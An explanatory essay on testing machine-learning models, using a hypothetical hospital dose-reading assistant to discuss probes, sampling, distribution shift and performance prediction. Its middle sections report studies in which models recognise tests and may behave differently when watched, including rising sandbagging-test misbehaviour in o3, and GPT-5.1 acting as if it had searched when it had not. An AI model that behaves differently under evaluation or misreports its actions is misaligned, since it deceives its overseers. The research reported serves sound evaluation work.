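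If slips during a long task are the problem, catching them one by one should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each request to the language model covers a single move, and the system keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and the votes are independent with only one competing wrong answer, the system chooses the right move with probability

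pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves without an error. If the system samples answers for each move until one leads by four votes (k = 4), it has about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. The system also discards answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, to reduce the repeated mistakes that voting can't remove.

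The collapse was therefore real for 2025 models, and neither output limits nor impossible puzzles fully explain it. But the original test couldn't separate a model that lacked a method for continuing from one that had the method but made a mistake in carrying it out.

### Competence and performance

*Competence* is what a model can do under suitable conditions, and *performance* is what it does under the conditions of a particular test. The distinction comes from linguistics, where it separates a speaker's knowledge of a language from the slips they make when speaking. A failed probe shows poor performance, but it is evidence of missing competence only if the tester has ruled out other causes, such as a limit on output.

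The company's promise is about performance. Suppose the assistant reads each medicine correctly, but its output during the test breaks off after 30 medicines. If the product has that limit too, a patient with 35 medicines gets an incomplete list, however competent the assistant is. If only the test software has the limit, the failure won't happen at the hospitals and shouldn't count. Competence matters more when the company decides what to repair. Splitting long letters into parts could fix the incomplete lists, but it wouldn't help an assistant that can't interpret a tapering schedule.

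A tester should suspect an unintended cause when answers break off, when errors increase with the length of an item whether or not it contains the suspected feature, or when every model scores zero on the same items. Several checks help:

- Have a pharmacist answer every item first, to make sure that it has an answer.
- Add control items of the same length and format without the suspected feature.
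- Record where in the answer the first mistake occurs.
- Ask for the same information in a second format.

### Failures nobody imagined

Probes can also make a model look more robust than it is, because they reveal only the failures that somebody thought to look for. The dose reader might pass every probe on tablet strengths, insulin and stopped medicines, then fail at a children's hospital that writes doses per kilogram of body weight.

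*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour at the time, so good results on the behaviours it did track were no evidence that this one was absent.

Some tests can hardly fail. CheckList's tests for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, include changes that shouldn't make a model more confident in its answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth, in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (2023), found that their model's average confidence on the test suite was already 0.97. Confidence had so little room to rise that a pass meant very little. Running each probe on a deliberately faulty model would show whether the probe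 can fail.

A gap in the probes usually shows up as an error in a real letter that no probe would have caught. To find such errors, the company needs pharmacists to check randomly chosen letters without a list of expected faults. It can then write a new probe for each kind of error they find.

### Training on the probes

Training a model on items like those in a probe usually raises its score, but it can also replace one shortcut with another. This seems to have happened when BERT was retrained on the HANS templates.

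Luz de Araujo and Roth measured how far the improvement carries over to tests left out of training. They trained BERT models on CheckList suites for sentiment analysis, recognising paraphrased questions, and reading comprehension. In some runs they left out one test, such as the one that changes people's names. In others they left out a group of related tests, such as everything about negation, or a whole type, such as every invariance test.

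The table gives their combined score, averaged over several training methods. This score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the left-out tests and the score on ordinary test data, so it is low if either one is low.

| Left out of training | Sentiment | Paraphrases | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | 86.0 | 75.0 | 49.2 |
| A group of related tests | 78.2 | 72.2 | 46.7 |
| A whole type of test | 69.5 | 71.6 | 43.5 |

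Scores were highest when the training data included items from every test, even though the models were scored on new items. Randomly splitting a probe's items into training and test sets therefore isn't enough to reveal the problem.

Some of the improvement was real. The best sentiment models scored 18.4 points higher on a left-out test, and 12.8 points higher on a left-out group, than models that had never trained on a suite. For reading comprehension, the largest gains were only 4.7 and 0.5 points respectively, and the 0.5-point gain could have been due to chance.

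Training a model on one test can also make it worse at a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". A model trained only on pairs like the first may learn that swapping the names never changes the meaning, and then get every pair like the second wrong.

The most extreme failure involved a sentiment model whose final training used only tests that compare answers before and after a change. A model can pass many of these tests by always giving the same answer. The sentiment model labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, though 47% were. On the suite's simple items with known answers, it labelled only 0.3% negative, though 43% were.

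The damage showed up on ordinary test data, where the average score was 67.5 when the final stage of training used only the suite and 88.0 when it also included ordinary examples. The company should therefore run an ordinary test after every repair, and withhold whole kinds of probe from the developers, not just individual items. If the assistant passes the probes it was trained on but fails a new kind that tests the same ability, the repair was too narrow.

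### Recognising a test

Another weakness of artificial items is that a model may recognise them as a test. This ability to tell a test from real use is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score won't predict its behaviour in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise naturally. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and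 Google did better than older ones from the same company.

These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Conversations written by Claude models generally looked more real to every judge than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Differences between the models that wrote the conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed.

Models may also be recognising the format of a test rather than its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models beat chance at telling tests from real chats, with a best AUROC of 0.714. When both tests and real chats could have either test-like or casual formatting, the best score fell to 0.622, and several high-scoring models dropped to about chance. The distinction can also appear in a model's internal activations. *Evaluation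 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use these to separate test prompts from real ones in each of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7.

### Which way the score moves

A model that recognises a test could score too high or too low. It may behave better because its answer will be graded, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse because a simulation has no real consequences, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

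Nayan and colleagues found that changing only the framing of harmful requests shifted models' behaviour in both directions. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess the answer reduced the average share of requests they complied with from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Only 21 of that experiment's 140 comparisons for individual models were statistically significant. In a separate experiment, one model's outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when requests were framed as hypothetical instead of real.

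In March 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that during one stage of training, before any safety training, OpenAI's o3 model began to write more often that it was being tested. It did so in 2% of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, at the start of the stage and in 20.6% at the end. They also tracked how often the model reasoned more broadly about how somebody might grade or monitor its answer. Between that stage and release, this reasoning became more common in a test of deliberate underperformance, and bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of falsifying records, both the reasoning and the bad behaviour fell sharply. Evaluators therefore can't tell which way a score is biased from how much of this reasoning a model does.

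Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would in use. However, the effect may often be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which compliance rates differed by more than 1% between contexts for only five of 25 models. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability.

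There is good evidence that models can often recognise tests, but much less that this changes their scores by a large or predictable amount. The evidence is weakest for tests of ability, such as reading doses. The company can check for an effect by putting the same prescriptions in realistic letters and in a bare list headed "Test items". If accuracy differs, it should rely on the results from the letters, although the layout could also have caused the difference.

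### Tests built from production conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests realistic by building them from past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the failure rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded its real replies in the same way and compared the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

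The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. Researchers showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100% for traditional tests, including mathematics problems and coding tasks. The clues in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

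Replaying conversations also gave better forecasts than OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. Forecasts from the replays were right about whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also used results from earlier models to convert scores on the difficult prompts into expected real-world rates. The replay estimates were closer than these to the true rate for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour.

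The difficult prompts may have been worse predictors because the model recognised them, but they also covered different topics and came from cases chosen for being hard, and either of these could also have made them poor predictors. Overall, the replay did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed.

Replay also depends on reproducing the conditions of real use. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on the calculator trick, with 1.7 cases forecast per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. In a separate experiment on coding, they used a language model to imitate the tools that a coding assistant calls. At first, a second model misclassified the imitation as real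 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code files and examples of earlier tool results, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The company could do something similar by asking each hospital to run the new assistant on last month's letters, with the same prompt, stock lists and output limits it will use in practice. Pharmacists would then check the doses the assistant reports. Such a test is much less useful for very rare errors. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so a tester who suspects such a failure still needs to write a probe for it.

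## Drawing a broad sample of realistic inputs

The promise covers 40 hospitals, so the company has to choose letters in a way that lets it draw conclusions about all 40. The company would learn little from running the assistant on last month's letters if a single ward had written them all.

### From a population to a sample

The target population is future letters, say those written in the 12 months when the certificate is valid. These don't exist yet, so the tester needs a *sampling frame*, a list of real items to draw from in place of the population. Here the frame could be every letter the 40 hospitals completed in the past three months. The tester should get the letters from the hospitals' record systems, because doctors who volunteer letters may send their tidier ones. This frame misses illnesses that occur only outside those months and letters from any clinic that still writes by hand.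 The tester should either add the missing letters or exclude them from the certificate's claim.

The tester then divides the frame into *strata*, non-overlapping groups that together include every letter, and draws a separate random sample from each. Each hospital should be a stratum, because a random draw of 400 letters from the whole frame would include only about four from a hospital that writes 1% of them. The tester can divide each hospital's letters further by type. A program can count the medicines in every letter and search for words like "weekly", so nobody has to read the whole frame to measure each stratum.

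To estimate the overall error rate, the tester weights the measured rate p̂_h in each stratum *h* by that stratum's share W_h of the population:

p̂ = Σ W_h · p̂_h

The shares in the sample don't have to match the shares in the population. Suppose 10% of letters are complex, with weekly medicines or tapering doses, and the assistant gets 5% of the complex letters and 0.4% of the routine ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.86%. The table shows three ways to divide a sample of 4,000 letters, with approximate margins of error in percentage points at 95% confidence.

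| Routine letters | Complex letters | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for complex letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 400 | ±0.28 | ±2.1 |
| 2,800 | 1,200 | ±0.24 | ±1.2 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | ±0.27 | ±1.0 |

Tripling the number of complex letters makes both estimates more precise, but 4,000 letters are still too few to certify a 1% limit for an assistant whose true rate is this close to it. An error in the weights could also change the verdict, because the true rate would be 1.09% if 15% of letters were complex instead of 10%.

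Within each stratum, a computer should pick the letters at random, using a rule the tester wrote down beforehand. If a chosen letter is long or badly scanned, nobody should swap it for an easier one.

### Labels and exclusions

Two pharmacists should read each letter independently, without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third should settle any disagreement. The company should keep the disputed letters in the test, even though their right answers are less certain, because they are probably also harder for the assistant. Suppose the pharmacists disagree about 3% of letters, and the assistant gets 20% of those and 0.5% of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%. If the company discards the disputed letters, it will measure 0.5% and wrongly conclude that the assistant meets the limit.

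Some exclusions are unavoidable, for instance when a patient refuses permission. The tester should record how many letters were removed for each reason and from which strata, then calculate how much the missing letters could change the error rate. If the company excludes 2% of the letters and finds errors in 0.6% of the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.6%. If the limit is 1%, the true rate could be on either side of it, so even a small number of exclusions needs an explanation.

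### Where realistic inputs come from

The hospitals' own archives are the best source of test inputs for the dose reader, but a tester can't always get inputs from the places where people will use a model. The main alternatives differ in how well they represent future use.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Real inputs, at the rates at which people send them | They reflect current users, who may differ from future ones |
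| Other institutions | Real inputs from places that played no part in development | The tester has to argue that these places resemble the target |
| Later dates | They reveal changes over time | One later period may not resemble the next |
| Newly commissioned items | They are new, and contain no private data | Writers choose what to include and how often |

Logs can be misleading even when complete. If doctors use an early version of the assistant only for short letters, its log will contain few long ones. Once they trust it, they may start sending the long letters too. Similarly, OpenAI's replay of past conversations could only forecast behaviour on the kinds of requests people were already making.

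Commissioned items are most useful when privacy rules prevent testers from using real ones. A pharmacist can write a convincing letter, but 500 invented letters will contain errors and odd layouts only as often as the writers think to include them. Testers can use counts from real archives to set the mix of medicines and letter lengths, but they can't do this for details that nobody has counted.

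### Sampling by environment

Testing on whole environments that the developers never used is a well-established design. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which every item has a label for its environment, such as a hospital, a camera or a software project. They describe the data as a mixture

P = Σ q_d · P_d

where P_d is the distribution of environment *d* and q_d is its share of the data. A tester can give all the weight to environments with no share of the training data, which measures performance in new places. Alternatively, the tester can keep the same environments and change their shares, which measures how the model copes when a group that was rare in training becomes common. The company's promise needs new places.

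The table shows results from five of the datasets, for models with standard training. Each row has its own measure, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | What is new in the test | Comparison score | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying animals in photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |
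| Finding wheat heads in field images | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The comparison scores don't all mean the same thing. Densely planted wheat is harder to count, so a model might do badly on images from one country even if it had trained on others from there. To rule this out, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test countries, then tested both models on other images from those countries. The drop of 13.7 points therefore isn't due only to harder images. They did the same for the satellite images.

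For the tumour images, the comparison score comes from the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point drop could reflect harder images at the new hospital rather than poor generalisation. The company could separate these two causes in its own tests by fine-tuning a second assistant on some of a new hospital's letters and testing both assistants on the rest. It doesn't need to do this to check its promise, because a wrong dose is an error whatever the cause.

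WILDS isn't a broad sample of distribution shifts, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large performance drops. They left out others where a real shift did little harm, including some that tested object recognition for driving in new locations and the classification of reviews from later years. A drop in all ten datasets therefore doesn't show how often models fail in new environments. The tumour test also used equal numbers of images with and without tumours, so its results don't estimate accuracy at the tumour rates a hospital would see.

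The number of environments matters as well as the number of items. The tumour dataset has 455,954 images but only five hospitals, so even a precise score at one new hospital is weak evidence about the next. The animal dataset has 323 cameras, which the researchers divided at random between training and testing. The company can sample all 40 of its hospitals, so it doesn't have to infer one hospital's error rate from another's. If it wanted to include hospitals that hadn't signed up yet, it would have to treat the 40 as a small sample of hospitals.

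### A small change in the selection rule

Even a careful attempt to repeat an earlier sample can produce a different one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether years of competition on the same test images had produced models that did well only on those images.

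The researchers collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Paid workers viewed grids of images and selected those that showed a given object, with at least ten workers seeing each image. The share of workers who chose an image is its *selection frequency*. The researchers estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and drew ten new images per category to match it.

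Accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old one. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models kept almost the same ranking, and better models tended to lose slightly less. Newer models gained slightly more on the new set than on the old one, whereas they should have gained less if developers had been fitting them to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

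They then drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for using the workers' votes.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

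All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, and each selection rule sounds reasonable. Yet the choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest modern models in the study. A tester who reports only that the images were "real photographs checked by people" leaves out the selection rule, the detail that mattered most.

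### Noise in the selection scores

The large drop in accuracy was puzzling because the rule that matched ImageNet's distribution should have produced an equally difficult test set, and its images even had a slightly higher average selection frequency than ImageNet's own (73% against 71%). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to chance variation in the workers' votes.

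They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time and seem to match, but in ten more flips it will probably land heads only about five times.

Something similar happened with the photographs. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter, so most had high true selection frequencies, while the Flickr candidates included many unclear images. A candidate that scored 75% was therefore more likely to have a true frequency below 75% than above it, while an ImageNet image with the same score was more likely to have one above it. As a result, matching the scores paired ImageNet's images with candidates that were less clear on average.

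Using more workers per image reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one version of a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues use, with *n* workers per image, a share n/(n + 4) of the new set has the intended distribution, and the remaining 4/(n + 4) still has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. That remainder is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

To check the explanation, the researchers showed images from both sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. Both averages were higher than in the original study, probably because the researchers had paid the workers more and screened them. They therefore also looked for the bias in the original votes by repeating the matching with only five workers per image. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation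 predicts.

They then estimated how large the drop would have been if the two sets had really been matched.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new images to match the 40-worker scores | 5.7 points |
| Also correct for noise by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Model the true selection frequencies directly | 3.6 points (±1.5) |

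By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 69%. The exact share depends on the statistical model, which doesn't allow for some workers being stricter than others. The correction also weakens part of the argument against overfitting to the old test set. In the original analysis, each point gained on the old set was associated with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. After correction, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the newer models no longer had a clear extra gain on the new set.

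The company could make the same mistake by asking a few pharmacists to rate each letter's clarity, then choosing letters from the new hospitals with the same ratings as its development letters. If the new hospitals' letters are generally less clear, the chosen ones will be less clear than their ratings suggest. For the promise, the company shouldn't match on clarity at all, because the sample should reflect how clear the hospitals' letters actually are. If it wants to match for a comparison, it should have different pharmacists rate the chosen letters again.

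### Realistic variety or controlled comparison

Evaluators can use a broad sample of realistic inputs to estimate how often a model fails, but the results usually don't show why it succeeds. Researchers who study the mind disagree about how much this matters, and their disagreement also applies to model testing.

In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue that findings from simple experiments often don't generalise because the experiments leave out conditions that change how a system works. They compare this to studying the heart only in patients who are lying down, which gives very consistent measurements but doesn't show how the heart responds to running.

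Mice, for example, typically take about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach roughly 67% accuracy in a standard laboratory task with two choices. Yet mice exploring a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route to a reward after finding it only about ten times. The tasks are too different to compare learning speeds directly, but anyone who had seen only the two-choice task would badly underestimate how fast mice can learn.

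Their example from brain research is stronger, because it concerns a dispute that simple experiments had failed to settle. Researchers disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region associated with memory, to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Some found that damage to the region impaired performance on "complex" objects, and others did not. A later group ran the images from all the earlier experiments through the same computer vision model. People needed the region when the model failed to identify the odd object, but not when it succeeded. The earlier studies had used the word "complex" for both kinds of image.

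In the essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen warns researchers against "setting your own homework", or designing a simple task with the structure their theory predicts. For example, a tester who believes that the dose reader's only weakness is word order might write letters that differ only in word order.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue for controlled experiments. They criticise the claim that neural networks are the best models of human vision, which rests largely on how well the networks predict people's responses and brain activity across large sets of images. They point out that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in completely different ways.

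Their main evidence is that networks with good prediction scores fail to reproduce most findings from psychology experiments. They also show how averaging can hide such failures. One study compared photographs with line drawings to test whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture and colour. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how closely networks resemble the visual system, averaged the results across all the study's conditions, so a network could score well overall even if it relied on the wrong feature.

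Bowers and colleagues want researchers to use *severe tests*, which a model is very likely to fail if it is wrong in the relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a discussion of their work, states a weaker requirement, that results agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding a flaw. A large enough random sample of letters is a severe test of a claim about the overall error rate, but if nearly every letter puts the dose first, it is a poor test of the claim that the assistant doesn't use the first number it finds.

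The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Carvalho and Lampinen want realistic experiments to supplement simple ones, not replace them, and Lampinen recommends changing one feature at a time within realistic material, as editing a real discharge letter does. In a comment on Lampinen's essay, a member of the Bowers team replies that people come to the laboratory after a lifetime of varied experience, so even artificial images can show how their vision works. Pretrained models have also already been trained on a great deal of varied data, which is a good reason to take their failures on simple probes seriously.

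### Sampling from a space of experiments

A tester can also sample the conditions of a controlled experiment. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose this for the social sciences, where they think separate experiments rarely add up to general knowledge. For example, studies still reach conflicting conclusions about whether groups outperform people working alone, after a century of research. Researchers chose the task, time limit, rewards and participants separately for each study, and usually treated those choices as unimportant, so nobody can tell which choices explain the conflict.

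One approach is to list the possible settings before running any experiments. These settings form a *design space*, in which each point is one complete experiment. Researchers then draw experiments from the whole space, use the results to improve their theories, and test those theories on further points. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) describes the same basic choice between picking conditions on a hunch and drawing them at random from a stated range.

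For the dose reader, the experiment might compare letters that give the dose first with letters that give the tablet strength first. The context could vary across 30 medicines, six layouts, four letter lengths and five hospital templates, which makes 3,600 combinations. The tester could draw 200 of these at random and test both word orders in each. The tester could then estimate the average effect of word order across all 3,600 combinations, and might find that the effect is much larger in tables than in prose. Testing 200 pairs of methotrexate letters in one layout would only measure the effect for that medicine in that layout.

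This average still isn't an error rate for the hospitals, because a uniform draw gives every combination the same chance, including some that doctors rarely write and perhaps some that make no sense, such as a medicine in a form nobody manufactures. The tester can remove impossible combinations and weight the rest by how often they occur in the archives. Choosing the dimensions is harder. If nobody lists scanning quality, the experiment won't show how the model handles blurred letters, while a random sample from the archives would probably include some.

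### Finding natural hard cases with a hypothesis

A tester can search real inputs for cases that a hypothesis predicts will be hard, instead of writing difficult ones. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, did this with a large collection of labelled photographs. They hypothesised that image models rely too much on context, for instance by using grass as a sign that a picture contains a cow. Their test suite, NOOCH, contains *hard positives*, in which the object appears without its usual context, and *hard negatives*, in which the context appears without the object.

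They tried two definitions of context for finding such images automatically. The first uses the other things in the picture. A background such as grass counts as context for cows if, on average, it covers more of the picture than the cows do in training pictures that contain cows. The threshold for this difference was 5% of the picture. The second uses the overall scene, which they call the gist. People had written five captions for each photograph, and a language model turned these into embeddings. A picture of a cow is a hard positive if its caption embeddings are unlike the average for pictures with cows.

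The object and gist definitions pick out different photographs. A photograph of cows on pavement is a hard case under the object definition because there is no grass, but not under the gist definition because the picture is plainly about cows. A photograph of a giraffe with a few cows in a grassy field behind it is a hard case only under the gist definition, because the cows are not its main subject.

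Madras and Zemel used both definitions to compare training methods on 12 objects, such as cars, bowls and kites. They also used Waterbirds, an artificial test made by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The table shows AUROC on the hard cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Reweighting* gives more weight to rare combinations of object and context during training. *Group DRO* focuses training on whichever combination the model handles worst at that point.

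| Training method | Waterbirds | Hard cases by objects | Hard cases by gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.691 | 0.865 | 0.826 |
| Reweighting | 0.744 | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| Group DRO | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.849 |

On natural photographs, Group DRO is only slightly better than reweighting under the object definition and no better under the gist definition, although it looks like a major advance on Waterbirds. For some objects, which method did better depended on the definition. On surfboards, Group DRO scored 0.960 against 0.939 for ordinary training under the object definition, but 0.882 against 0.913 under the gist definition.

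This is probably because both special methods received labels for the object and its strongest context during training. Those labels match the Waterbirds test almost perfectly, the object definition fairly well and the gist definition least well. A test can therefore make a method look better than it is by defining difficulty in the same terms that the method uses to learn.

None of these scores estimates performance on ordinary photographs. Madras and Zemel chose the 12 objects for which an ordinary model's performance dropped most on cases that were hard by the object definition, and then chose unusual images for each set. The photographs are also in-distribution because they come from the same collection as the training images, so the suite tests rare situations rather than new sources.

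The company could search the hospitals' archives in the same way for letters that put the tablet strength before the dose, and count them to see how common that order is. If most came from one hospital's old template, the company would also have to swap the order in some of them and run the assistant again, to check that the template wasn't causing the errors.

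## Predicting untested performance from average scores

Suppose a 41st hospital wants the assistant next week, and no pharmacist has time to check its letters. The company wants to predict the new hospital's error rate from the scores it already has from other hospitals. Researchers have developed several methods for this, but each uses an assumption in place of the missing test results, so the company has to decide whether that assumption is good enough for a certificate.

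### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues tested image models on ImageNetV2, all the models lost accuracy but their ranking hardly changed. Taori, Dave and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2020 on several other sets of natural images. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how widely the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data from the training source against its accuracy on data from a different source. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line.

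The line is clearest after a *probit transformation*, which replaces each accuracy with

z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Its inverse converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. This transformation stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% covers about the same distance as from 50% to 60%. Without it, a straight line would eventually predict accuracies above 100%.

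The table shows how closely the points followed a line, measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Training data and shifted data | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, then ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, then images from later years | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, then new cameras (pretrained models) | 0.88 |
| Animal photographs, then new cameras (models trained from scratch) | 0.54 |
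| Small photographs, then the same kind with random noise added | 0.44 |

For tumour images from a new hospital, the case most like the dose reader's, Miller and colleagues found no precise line. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

Where a line does exist, it gives a fairer way to compare models. *Effective robustness* is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy on familiar data. Suppose the company tests many versions of its assistant at one new hospital and finds the line

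z_new = 0.9 × z_old − 0.2

A version that reads 99.5% of development letters correctly has z_old = 2.58, so the line predicts z_new = 2.12, or 98.3% correct at the new hospital. If the version gets 99.0% right there, its effective robustness is 0.7 percentage points. A version whose accuracy there matches the prediction has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Checking the company's promise would also require a precise line. The predicted error rate in the example is 1.7%, but if the line is off by 0.2 on the probit scale, the true rate could be as low as 1.0% or as high as 2.8%. A line can fit very well across models with accuracies from 50% to 99% and still be too imprecise to show whether one good model meets a 1% limit.

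The company also needs correct answers for the new hospital's letters to draw the line. Once it has them, it can test the assistant on those letters directly. The line saves work only if the company assumes that a line from one hospital also applies at another, and the tumour images are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Why there is sometimes a line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions with spread σ, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. A classifier separates them with a flat boundary perpendicular to a unit vector θ. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

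Now suppose the shift moves the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, moves the other centre to match, and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

z_new = (α/γ) × z_old + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

The first term is a straight line. The second differs from model to model but is usually tiny, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand. The size of θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 in 100,000 dimensions. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, every classifier that starts at 97.7% accuracy falls to about 91.9%.

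Predicting performance from average scores depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models learnt. A shortcut breaks that condition. If one version of the assistant reports the first number after the drug's name and another reads the whole prescription, they may score the same on development letters, but only the first will fail at a hospital that puts the tablet strength first. Miller and colleagues also point out that the linear relationship between scores before and after a shift can fail if someone who knows the models chooses the shift, or if pretraining data contain information about it.

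The shape of the clouds matters too. The theory predicts a line if the shift multiplies the data's spread by the same factor in every direction. It doesn't predict one if the shift adds equal noise in every direction to data that vary more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues tested this with the small photographs, giving the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

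Pretraining makes it harder to know which line applies. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed the same line as other models on the satellite images, but a different one on the animal photographs. The dose reader starts from somebody else's pretrained model, so a line fitted to other kinds of model may not apply to it.

### When better models do worse

Even a line that fits well can hide failures, because each point is an average. Suppose the company compares two versions of the assistant at a hospital that writes 300 of its letters in prose and 700 as tables.

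| Letters read correctly | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Development hospitals | 97% | 94% |
| New hospital, prose | 98% | 80% |
| New hospital, tables | 90% | 93% |
| New hospital, all letters | 92.4% | 89.1% |

Version A is better at the development hospitals and better overall at the new one, as accuracy on the line would predict. But it is worse on tables, which make up 70% of the new hospital's letters. At another hospital where 95% of letters are tables, version A would get 90.4% right and version B 92.4%, so the company would have chosen the wrong version for that hospital.

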